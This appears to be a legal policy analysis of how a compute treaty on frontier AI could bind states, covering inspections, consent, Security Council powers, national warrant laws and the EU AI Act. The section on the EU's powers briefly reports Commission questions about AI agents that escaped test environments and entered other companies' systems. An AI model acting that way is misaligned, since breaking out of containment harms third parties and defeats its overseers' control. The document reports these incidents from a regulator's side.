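The Financial Action Task Force has used market pressure for more than 25 years, without a treaty. A country whose money-laundering controls do badly in an assessment normally has a year to improve. If it does not improve enough, the organisation may put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, with an action plan and deadlines. The worst cases go on the "black list", and the organisation tells governments to require extra checks on transactions with them and sometimes to impose stronger restrictions. In October 2025 North Korea, Iran and Myanmar were on the black list.

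The grey list carries no formal penalty, but banks and investors react to it. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, so the true effect may be smaller. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listing also made governments quicker to pass laws against terrorist financing.

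Countries can face this pressure without having joined anything. The organisation's first list, in June 2000, named 15 non-members, including Russia, Israel and the Philippines. Russia passed new laws, came off the list in 2002 and joined the organisation in 2003.

A list of countries with weak AI rules could work in a similar way, with chip makers and cloud companies taking the role of the banks. It might be even more effective, since C can find another bank more easily than another source of advanced chips. But North Korea and Iran have stayed on the black list for years, so a government willing to endure the pressure can refuse to comply. The pressure also falls unevenly. Turkey and South Africa, both members, have spent time on the grey list, but the United States never has, even though assessors found serious gaps in its rules on anonymous companies in 2016. The countries that make the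 chips would probably face just as little pressure from a compute list.

### Lawful bargaining or no real choice

Supporters of such conditions can point out that A has no general duty to sell chips to anyone, and has a good reason to ask what C will do with them, because a dangerous model trained in C could harm people in A. States routinely attach conditions to what they offer, as the European Union does when a country wants to join. And if economic need made consent invalid, poor countries would suffer most, because nobody could rely on their promises.

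Opponents can answer that C is legally free to refuse but cannot do so in practice. Suppose C has 100,000 chips and has to replace a fifth of them each year. An embargo would leave it with 80,000 working chips after one year and none after five. C could buy elsewhere if only A refused to sell, but under Belfield's agreement all the important suppliers would refuse together. C would then have to accept rules that it had little part in writing, which is a loss of what Simpson calls legislative equality.

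Domestic contract law gives more weight to one party's dependence on the other than treaty law does, but dependence alone is rarely enough to set a contract aside. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court decided a case about a small travel agency that earned most of its income from selling tickets for Pakistan International Airlines. The airline cut the agency's supply of tickets and offered new terms that required the agency to give up its claims for unpaid commission. The agency had little choice but to sign. The court upheld the agreement because the airline had threatened only what it was entitled to do and believed in good faith that it did not owe the money.

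By the same reasoning, C's consent under Belfield's agreement would be valid. C would also pass Anzilotti's test, since its dependence on foreign chips is practical and gives no state legal authority over it. But the pressure can still be unfair. The WTO's judges have given some guidance on what makes a trade condition acceptable. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the judges found that it had discriminated, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others. They upheld the ban in 2001, after the United States changed its approach. By this standard, a condition on chips would be easier to defend if A negotiated with every buyer, accepted different ways of reaching the same level of safety and gave C time to comply. It would be easier still to defend if A opened its own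 data centres to inspection on the same terms.

### Why the treaty does not bind D

D has neither signed nor ratified the treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state without its consent. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice applied the same principle to customs zones around Geneva that France wanted to abolish. France relied on the Treaty of Versailles, but the judges held that the treaty bound Switzerland, which was not a party, only as far as Switzerland had accepted it.

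Under Article 35, a treaty can impose a duty on an outsider such as D only if the parties intend to create that duty and D expressly accepts it in writing. If A and B announced a worldwide limit of 10^26 FLOP and D said nothing, the limit would not bind D.

A treaty can give rights to a state that has not joined more easily than it can impose obligations on it. Under Article 36, D is presumed to assent to a right until it indicates otherwise, but it must meet the conditions attached to using that right. A treaty could therefore offer chip-hours to every state that lets inspectors check how it uses them. If D took up the offer, A could argue that D had to admit the inspectors. D could reply that admitting inspectors is an obligation and needs written acceptance. The drafters could avoid this dispute by requiring D to accept the inspections in writing before it receives the chip-hours.

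A treaty rule can also become binding on states outside the treaty as customary law, a possibility Article 38 leaves open. A ban on the most dangerous training might become customary law if nearly all states observed it as a legal duty. A right to send inspectors is less likely to do so, because it depends on notice periods, quotas and an agency to carry out the inspections.

A and B still have some control over what happens in D. They can refuse to sell it chips, and they can forbid their own companies to train models there and punish them at home if they do.

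### What MIRI's drafts would allow against D

Scher and colleagues believe a halt to AI development has to cover every country. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Their proposal therefore includes measures against states that refuse to join.

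The If Anyone Builds It website's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier of the two drafts, has the most detailed list:

- Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-parties. They would need permission from the treaty's agency to sell them even ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or newer technology.
- The draft encourages parties to look for dangerous AI work in non-party countries with satellites and other intelligence methods.
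- Parties could restrict trade, freeze assets and refuse visas.
- As a last resort, a party with "credible evidence" could sabotage AI development through cyber operations, seize chip clusters or destroy them by military force.

The later draft keeps most of this. According to MIRI, it does not oblige parties to enforce the ban against outsiders, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. Under both drafts, a party that uses force must limit the harm to others, explain its reasons publicly and stop once the dangerous work has ended.

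Trade restrictions and visa bans are mostly lawful, because A may be unfriendly to D without breaking any duty to it. Breaking an agreement with D, for example by freezing assets that A had promised to protect, would need a better justification. The law on countermeasures lets a state break a duty to another state to make that state stop an unlawful act. But a training run in D is not unlawful merely because it violates a treaty that D never joined. Countermeasures also may not involve force, so they could not justify bombing a data centre even if D were a party. Sabotaging D's computers from abroad could not be justified as a countermeasure either unless D had first acted unlawfully, and it might count as force if it caused enough physical damage.

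The earlier draft bases military action on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments think a state may also strike just before an attack, but far fewer would accept a strike against a danger that might develop later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it argued that the reactor would one day produce nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

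A defender of the draft could answer that superintelligence would leave nobody alive to respond, so the last chance to prevent it is the only moment that matters. Even then, A would have to show that the particular run was likely to produce superintelligence. The If Anyone Builds It draft removes the need to show this by assuming that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence. That assumption would cover a run in D slightly above 10^24 FLOP, although developers had already trained dozens of models at that scale without causing a catastrophe. A treaty between A and B cannot impose the assumption on D. If A bombed D's data centre without a valid claim of self-defence, D would be the victim of an armed attack and could lawfully defend itself.

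The military clause could also void the treaty among its own members. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, and the ban on aggressive force is the standard example of such a norm. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) reports that some Commission members suggested "a treaty contemplating an unlawful use of force" as an example of a void treaty. Article 44(5) would not let the parties remove only the offending clause, so they might also lose the chip register and the inspections. A court would probably try to avoid this by reading the clause as covering only lawful force. The drafters could remove the risk by leaving any use of force to the Security Council.

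### Inspection by order of the Security Council

MIRI cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for legal military action against AI projects. Chapter VII provides a way to inspect a state that has not agreed to a particular inspection, but only the Security Council can use it. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then impose duties that bind every UN member. Under Article 103, those duties prevail over a state's other treaties.

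The inspections in Iraq are the best-known example. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687. It required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and any material usable for nuclear weapons. A special commission and the IAEA would inspect and oversee the destruction. The ceasefire depended on Iraq accepting these terms, and it did so three days later while protesting that it had no choice.

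Even if the resolution had been a treaty, Iraq could not have used Article 52 to invalidate it, because the Council had authorised the war. Iraq accepted the resolution but had very little control over the inspectors. In August 1991 the Council demanded that they have immediate and unrestricted access to any place they wanted to see. In September Iraqi forces surrounded an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days, trying to recover documents about Iraq's nuclear programme.

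The inspectors supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons and exposed a biological programme that Iraq had denied. But the inspections depended on repeated threats of force and on sanctions that badly harmed ordinary Iraqis. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators found no stockpiles. Forced access had worked better than many people believed at the time, although it never persuaded the governments that most distrusted Iraq.

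The Council can also impose duties on every state. Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, requires all states to prohibit non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials and exports. Several governments, including Pakistan, then a Council member, questioned whether 15 states should legislate for the whole world. The resolution set up a committee to review national reports but did not give anyone a right to inspect.

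A similar resolution on AI could require every state to license training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The Council would have to regard such runs as a threat to the peace, but it has interpreted that phrase broadly, applying it in 2014 to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. D would then have to license these runs without having joined any treaty on compute.

### Does joining the UN count as consent?

Legally, D did consent, because it ratified the Charter and promised in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. This is why D could not simply ignore an inspection order. But it would be misleading to say that D had agreed to the inspection of data centres. It accepted a procedure that put very few limits on what the Council could decide, unlike a compute treaty that fixed a range for its threshold.

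D's consent to the Charter is also harder to take back. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, although the governments at San Francisco accepted that a member might leave in exceptional circumstances. Indonesia announced in 1965 that it was leaving, and resumed its place the following year. Staying outside the UN would isolate a country so much that few governments would consider it a real option. Council-ordered inspection therefore comes closer to subordination than anything in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It remains consistent with sovereign equality because of a general promise that D, or an earlier government of D, made for other reasons.

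The veto protects the permanent members from the same treatment, since under Chapter VII they may use it even in cases about their own conduct. They can also use it to protect their allies. If A and B stand for the United States and China, the Council could order inspections in D but not in A or B without their agreement.

Chapter VII is therefore better suited to compute havens than to the leading AI developers. A general resolution modeled on Resolution 1540 would also bind the permanent members, but each of them could block a later finding that it had broken the rules. They accepted Resolution 1540 easily because it targeted terrorists and smugglers rather than their own arsenals. They would give up far more by accepting a limit on the training runs of American and Chinese companies.

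### The case against requiring consent

Some scholars think that international law gives consent too much weight. Preventing the release of a catastrophically dangerous AI model would be a global public good: everyone would benefit, and nobody could be excluded for not contributing. If states A, B and C stopped dangerous training, state D would be safer whether or not it stopped too. D could then earn money by hosting the training runs that the others had banned, and a single compute haven of this kind might undo what the other states had achieved.

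The American lawyer Andrew Guzman argued in *Against Consent* (2012) that requiring consent lets each state refuse any change that leaves it worse off, even if the world as a whole would gain enormously. States that gain could compensate those that lose in return for their agreement, but compensation is hard to negotiate, and every state has a reason to exaggerate its losses. Guzman wanted states to rely less on consent, without abolishing it, and to give more influence to international organisations, courts, the Security Council and non-binding norms.

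Nico Krisch, in *The Decay of Consent* (2014), agreed that a system based on consent is badly suited to providing global public goods. But he found that governments had not generally responded by moving to majority voting. Formal treaty-making still depended mostly on consent, and where governments had got round it, they had often used informal bodies, the Security Council or unilateral action by powerful states. The Financial Action Task Force is a good example of this, and a chip agreement among a handful of suppliers would be another.

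Krisch's findings suggest an objection to Guzman. If states relaxed the consent requirement, the most powerful governments might gain most of the new power. C can refuse to sign a treaty whatever the size of its army, and this may be the most useful thing legal equality gives a small state. Majority voting would protect C better than rule by A and B, but A and B are unlikely to accept a system in which others could outvote them on their own data centres.

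Another objection is that states may disagree about whether something is a public good. Most governments would like to stop a pandemic, but not all believe that a model trained above a given threshold threatens humanity, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that experts differ about the danger. D might sincerely think that a ban would deprive its people of better medicine without protecting them from anything. Asking for D's consent forces the ban's supporters to produce evidence that persuades others.

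Guzman could reply that D should not be able to risk everyone else's lives while the argument continues. Better evidence of danger would strengthen this reply, but it would also make D easier to persuade. Even then, inspectors would need D's engineers to explain the logs and D's police to let them in.

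## National constitutions and privately owned data centres

Ratifying the compute treaty binds state C but not the company that owns the data centre. Companies own most clusters that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, and national law protects their property and secrets, often through a constitution that no minister can set aside. C may therefore owe state B access to a building that C's officials cannot enter without a judge's permission.

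### When national law is an excuse

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not use its national law to justify failing to perform a treaty. If a state's courts block an inspection that the treaty requires, the state breaches the treaty just as it would if a minister had refused, because courts are part of the state.

In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexicans whom it had not properly told of their right to consular help. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that this judgment bound the United States under international law, but held that Texas did not have to apply it because Congress had passed no law giving it effect. Texas executed José Medellín that August, and the International Court of Justice later found that the United States had breached its order to prevent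 the execution. A cloud company could similarly win in A's highest court and leave A in breach of its obligations to B.

Article 46 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (Trans-Lex, 1969) makes one exception. A state can challenge its own consent if giving that consent violated national law on "competence to conclude treaties". The rule must have been of fundamental importance, and the violation must have been manifest, meaning that it would be obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith.

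Suppose C's president ratifies the treaty without the parliamentary vote that C's constitution requires, and C later argues that the treaty doesn't bind it. Nigeria made a similar argument against a 1975 boundary declaration that its head of state had signed with Cameroon. In 2002 the International Court of Justice agreed that rules about who may sign treaties are fundamental. But it held that a limit on a head of state's powers is not manifest unless the state has properly publicised it, and that Cameroon had no general duty to keep up with Nigerian constitutional law. B could therefore usually rely on C's ratification. B could also rely on an American president's acceptance of a compute agreement without the Senate's approval, because presidents have made thousands of agreements that way.

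Article 46 is of even less use to the data centre's owner, because it covers rules about who may conclude treaties, not rights against unreasonable searches. Yet American courts will not let a treaty override the Bill of Rights. The United States could therefore be bound by treaty to allow an inspection that its own courts would forbid, unless the negotiators or Congress prevented the conflict in advance.

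### American warrants for chemical inspectors

Congress tried to prevent it for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997 and passed an implementation act in October 1998. The text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site sets out this procedure for a privately owned plant:

1. The OPCW notifies the US National Authority, a role the act gives to the State Department. No inspection may take place without its authorisation.
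2. The National Authority sends the owner and the operator a written notice. For a routine inspection, it should do this within six hours if possible.
3. The government asks the owner or operator for consent, which they may withhold "for any reason or no reason".
4. If they refuse, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. The judge normally hears only the government's side, so the company cannot use the hearing to cause delay.
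5. Once the inspection has authorisation, anyone who wilfully refuses entry breaks the law.

The US Commerce Department obtains and executes the warrants, according to vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. The chemical weapons statute published by the Australian Government (2014) also provides for warrants, with separate kinds for international compliance inspections and challenge inspections.

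The American act allows routine inspections without any suspicion of wrongdoing. The judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government shows, among other things, that the site is subject to routine inspection and that the OPCW chose it by the agreed procedure. A law on compute could copy this for declared clusters. It would probably need to require some kind of warrant, because the Supreme Court exempts only a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing, from the warrant requirement, and in 2015 it declined to add hotels.

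For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. The act requires the government to give the judge the requesting state's evidence and any other evidence of a violation. The probable cause requirement is poorly suited to a procedure designed to settle suspicions. B may have only a satellite picture of an unexplained cooling plant, or a source whom it does not want to reveal to an American court. If B's evidence is too weak, the judge may have to refuse an inspection that the treaty requires.

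The act also protects trade secrets. If a company makes a basic case that inspectors took or disclosed its proprietary information without authorisation, the government has to disprove the claim or compensate the company. The government can try to recover the money from the inspector's home country if that country directed the inspector's actions. A foreign government that knowingly helped someone leak the information faces at least five years of sanctions, though the president may waive some or all of them. The parameters of a frontier model could be worth billions of dollars, so under a similar law for compute, A's taxpayers could have to cover a loss of that size if inspectors took or leaked them.

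Some of the exclusions could not carry over to compute. Inspections in the United States under the Chemical Weapons Convention do not extend to "research data" unless the convention requires it. Inspectors do not need most of that data at a chemical plant, but at an AI company the phrase could cover the logs of the training run they came to check.

### Whether national law kept the last word

Section 307 of the act lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection may threaten national security. The provision is still in the US Code, and it requires the president to use this power consistently with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons. Section 304 forbids sending samples collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory for analysis.

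The treaty leaves little room for such exceptions. Its reservations clause, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XXII*, bars reservations to the articles and allows reservations to the annexes only if compatible with the convention's object and purpose.

The warrants are the easiest part of the act to defend. The verification annex requires a state facing a challenge inspection to give the greatest access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations it may have" concerning property and searches. The other parties therefore accepted that a judge might be involved, though the annex forbids a state from using its constitution to hide a violation.

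The ban on exporting samples is more doubtful. The United States attached it to its ratification as a condition relating to the annex, so other governments at least knew about it. Inspectors can also analyse samples on site, or use American laboratories that the OPCW has approved. But inspectors who suspected the American government itself would be relying on laboratories in the country under suspicion. A compute treaty would have the same problem if A's law required every copied log to stay in A.

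The president's power to refuse an inspection is the hardest to reconcile with the treaty. Article IX requires states to admit challenge inspections, and no state may make a reservation to it. The act also came 18 months after ratification, too late to count as a reservation, which a state must make when it consents to a treaty. If a president used section 307 to turn away inspectors whom the treaty entitled to enter, the refusal would be lawful under the act but would breach the treaty. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the United States could not use the act to justify that breach.

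National law determines whether inspectors can enter a data centre, but not whether the United States has kept its treaty commitment. If US law blocked an inspection, the state seeking it would have a valid complaint but still no access, and other parties might pass similar laws.

The United States handled nuclear inspections better. The text of its Additional Protocol with the IAEA, in force since 2009, excludes activities of direct national security significance, so the IAEA knew about the exception and agreed to it. The exception is very wide, and a non-nuclear state could not have obtained it. But if A intends to keep its military clusters closed, B should learn this before ratifying rather than from a statute passed afterwards.

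### Comparable rules in China

China was more diplomatic about chemical inspections. In its statement of 25 April 1997, recorded in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, China said that states must not abuse challenge inspections or compromise security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. This reads as a warning about how others should use the treaty, and China did not claim a power to refuse an inspection in it.

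China's newer laws mainly target foreign governments that act without a treaty. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. In April 2026 the State Council issued 20 articles against unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction, meaning foreign measures that violate international law and harm Chinese interests. According to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), nobody may carry out such measures or help carry them out, and foreigners who promote them may be put on a list of "malicious" entities.

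The Ministry of Justice has already used these rules against the European Union. Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026) reports that in May the ministry declared an EU investigation of Nuctech, a maker of security scanners, unlawful. In August it did the same for an investigation of JD.com's planned takeover of the German retailer Ceconomy, and barred anyone from complying with the measures concerned.

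An inspection under a treaty that China had ratified should not count as unlawful jurisdiction, since China would have agreed to it. The rules also allow for treaty negotiations or other talks when China and another state both claim jurisdiction over the same conduct, according to Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire*, a law firm's analysis.

Another decree of April 2026 could also hinder auditors who track chips, because it places the collection of supply-chain information in China, including audits and on-site work, under closer scrutiny. According to Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction*, the decree ties such work to existing laws on data and national security without creating a new ban. A compute treaty would need a Chinese implementing law that clearly authorised the auditors.

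Under these laws, no warrant is needed if an American owner agrees to a chemical inspection, but a Chinese company willing to give its server logs to a foreign law enforcement agency still needs the Chinese government's permission.

### Three permissions for one data centre

At a government missile base, one state can give every permission an inspector needs. At the data centre in C that a company from A owns, three kinds of permission are involved:

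- Treaty consent is a state's acceptance of the compute treaty. A, B and C each give it for themselves, and A cannot give it for C.
- Host-state permission allows foreign officials to act in C. Only C can give it, either in advance by treaty or for a single visit.
- Company permission allows people to enter private property or use a private model. The owner gives it, but C's law can override a refusal, for example through a warrant.

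| Way of checking | Does C have to agree? | Does the company have to agree? | Does A have to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | No | No | No |
| Routine or challenge inspection under the treaty | Yes, by ratifying | No, if C's law can compel access | No |
| Visit by B's officials at the company's invitation | Yes, for that visit | Yes | Not to the visit, but its export law may limit what the company shows |
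| Inspection of the company's records at its headquarters in A | No, if the records are in A | No, if A's law can compel access | Yes, by treaty or for that visit |
| Remote test of a model by B's experts | Usually not | Yes | Not normally, but it may forbid the company to give access |

A cannot veto an inspection in C merely because the data centre's owner comes from A. A can give orders to its own company; for example, an American statute of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control even if it is stored abroad. But A cannot exempt the company's building from C's law. The company might claim compensation under an investment treaty between A and C, but that claim would not entitle it to keep the inspectors out.

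The answer changes if A's government owns the site. When one party has a military facility in another's territory, the Chemical Weapons Convention makes the owning state responsible for the inspection and the host state responsible for facilitating it. A state can also give up control over a data centre in its territory. In 2017 Luxembourg agreed to treat Estonia's "data embassy", a set of servers with copies of Estonian government records, as inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's consent to enter. If C made a similar promise to A, it could no longer admit B's inspectors without A's consent. A compute treaty should therefore require parties to disclose such arrangements and make both the owning and host governments responsible for access.

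### Europe's power to evaluate foreign models

The European Union can obtain information from companies in A without a treaty with A. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance (RGPD, *Article 91*). The documentation for a general-purpose model normally includes its training compute, which a compute treaty would also check.

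If the answers are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate the model under *Article 92* of the act. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses such risks. Outside experts can carry out the evaluation for the Commission.

Evaluators can get access that tells them far more than counting chips would. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists source code, model weights (the parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and allows access as extensive as the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did.

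These powers have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

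The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set that covered safety and outside evaluation, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, that covered copyright and training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which adds that a request is not a finding of a violation.

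On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments and entered other companies' systems. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen says that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She described information requests as the usual first step and said formal investigations were possible.

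The legal basis is access to the European market. A company from state A comes under the act when it offers its model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, and it must appoint a representative in the EU. The EU enforces its conditions at home, as in the *Lotus* example of an import ban, by blocking sales or collecting fines from assets in the EU. The duty belongs to the company, so A has promised nothing and the EU has no verification right against A.

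### The objection of extraterritorial reach

Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, objects that the act binds any provider worldwide whose models or systems reach users in the EU. She fears that compliance costs and fines will deter American investment and help China catch up. Her objection is mainly economic. A model sold in Paris has a clear link with France, and American regulators also expect foreign companies that sell in the United States to meet American rules.

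The objection is stronger when a model has little connection to the European market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the act. The connection may be real if the company uses such a model to run a service for Europeans. Market access would be a poor justification if the model stayed in a laboratory in A and served nobody in Europe, though B may most want to know about a model of this kind.

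An EU official who flew to state A to examine servers there would need A's permission. If the official stayed in Brussels and the company opened a remote connection, the Commission could argue that the company had merely handed over information. A could reply that an EU authority was examining computers in A and that a company facing a fine had not consented freely. The Budapest Convention's rule on data stored abroad also requires the company's consent to be voluntary.

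In 2024 the European Commission searched Nuctech's Dutch and Polish offices and demanded emails stored on servers in China. Nuctech argued that complying could break Chinese law. A European judge refused to suspend the demand, and China later condemned the investigation. A company in this position may have to disobey one of the two governments, and a treaty between them could prevent that.

Political pressure can also limit a power that courts have upheld. In 2011 the EU's highest court allowed the EU to charge airlines for emissions from entire flights to and from Europe, including the parts over other countries and the high seas. China barred its airlines from taking part, Congress authorised the American government to do the same, and the EU suspended the charge for most long-haul flights. The AI Act could meet similar resistance. In July 2026 President Trump threatened the EU with substantial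 tariffs after it fined Google almost $1 billion under a different law.

Even without such resistance, the AI Act would not fully replace a treaty. It excludes models used only for military purposes or national security, and it gives the Commission no right to search A for undeclared clusters.

### Evaluators who come by invitation

Before August 2026, European officials depended on companies to offer access to their models. In May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to its Mythos model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, was the only European authority that had tested Mythos directly. 고's *EU, AI 규제 칼 빼들었다…오픈AI·구글도 출시 전 심사받는다* reported in August that Anthropic had agreed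 to give the EU access after months of requests.

Britain had not obtained a right against the United States. If Anthropic had stopped the tests, Britain could have complained to the company, but the United States would not have broken any promise. A written contract would not have changed this. In 1952 the International Court of Justice held that an oil concession between Iran and a British company was not a treaty between Iran and Britain, even though the British government had helped bring it about. By the same reasoning, a contract between state B's institute and a developer in state A would not bind state A.

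A could also prevent the developer from fulfilling its contract. For example, the American order of June 2026 barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models would have covered a foreign government's testers unless it exempted them.

B may still learn a lot about a model from voluntary evaluations, and engineers can use them to try out methods that inspectors might use later. The company can explain its systems in more detail than a reluctant government would. But the company chooses what to show, as a government does when it invites inspectors.

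State A could make evaluators' access more dependable by promising State B in a treaty that A's developers will admit them. If a developer refused, B would have a claim against A. A would need a national law to compel the developer, probably with a warrant procedure quick enough to get the evaluators in before the training run finished.
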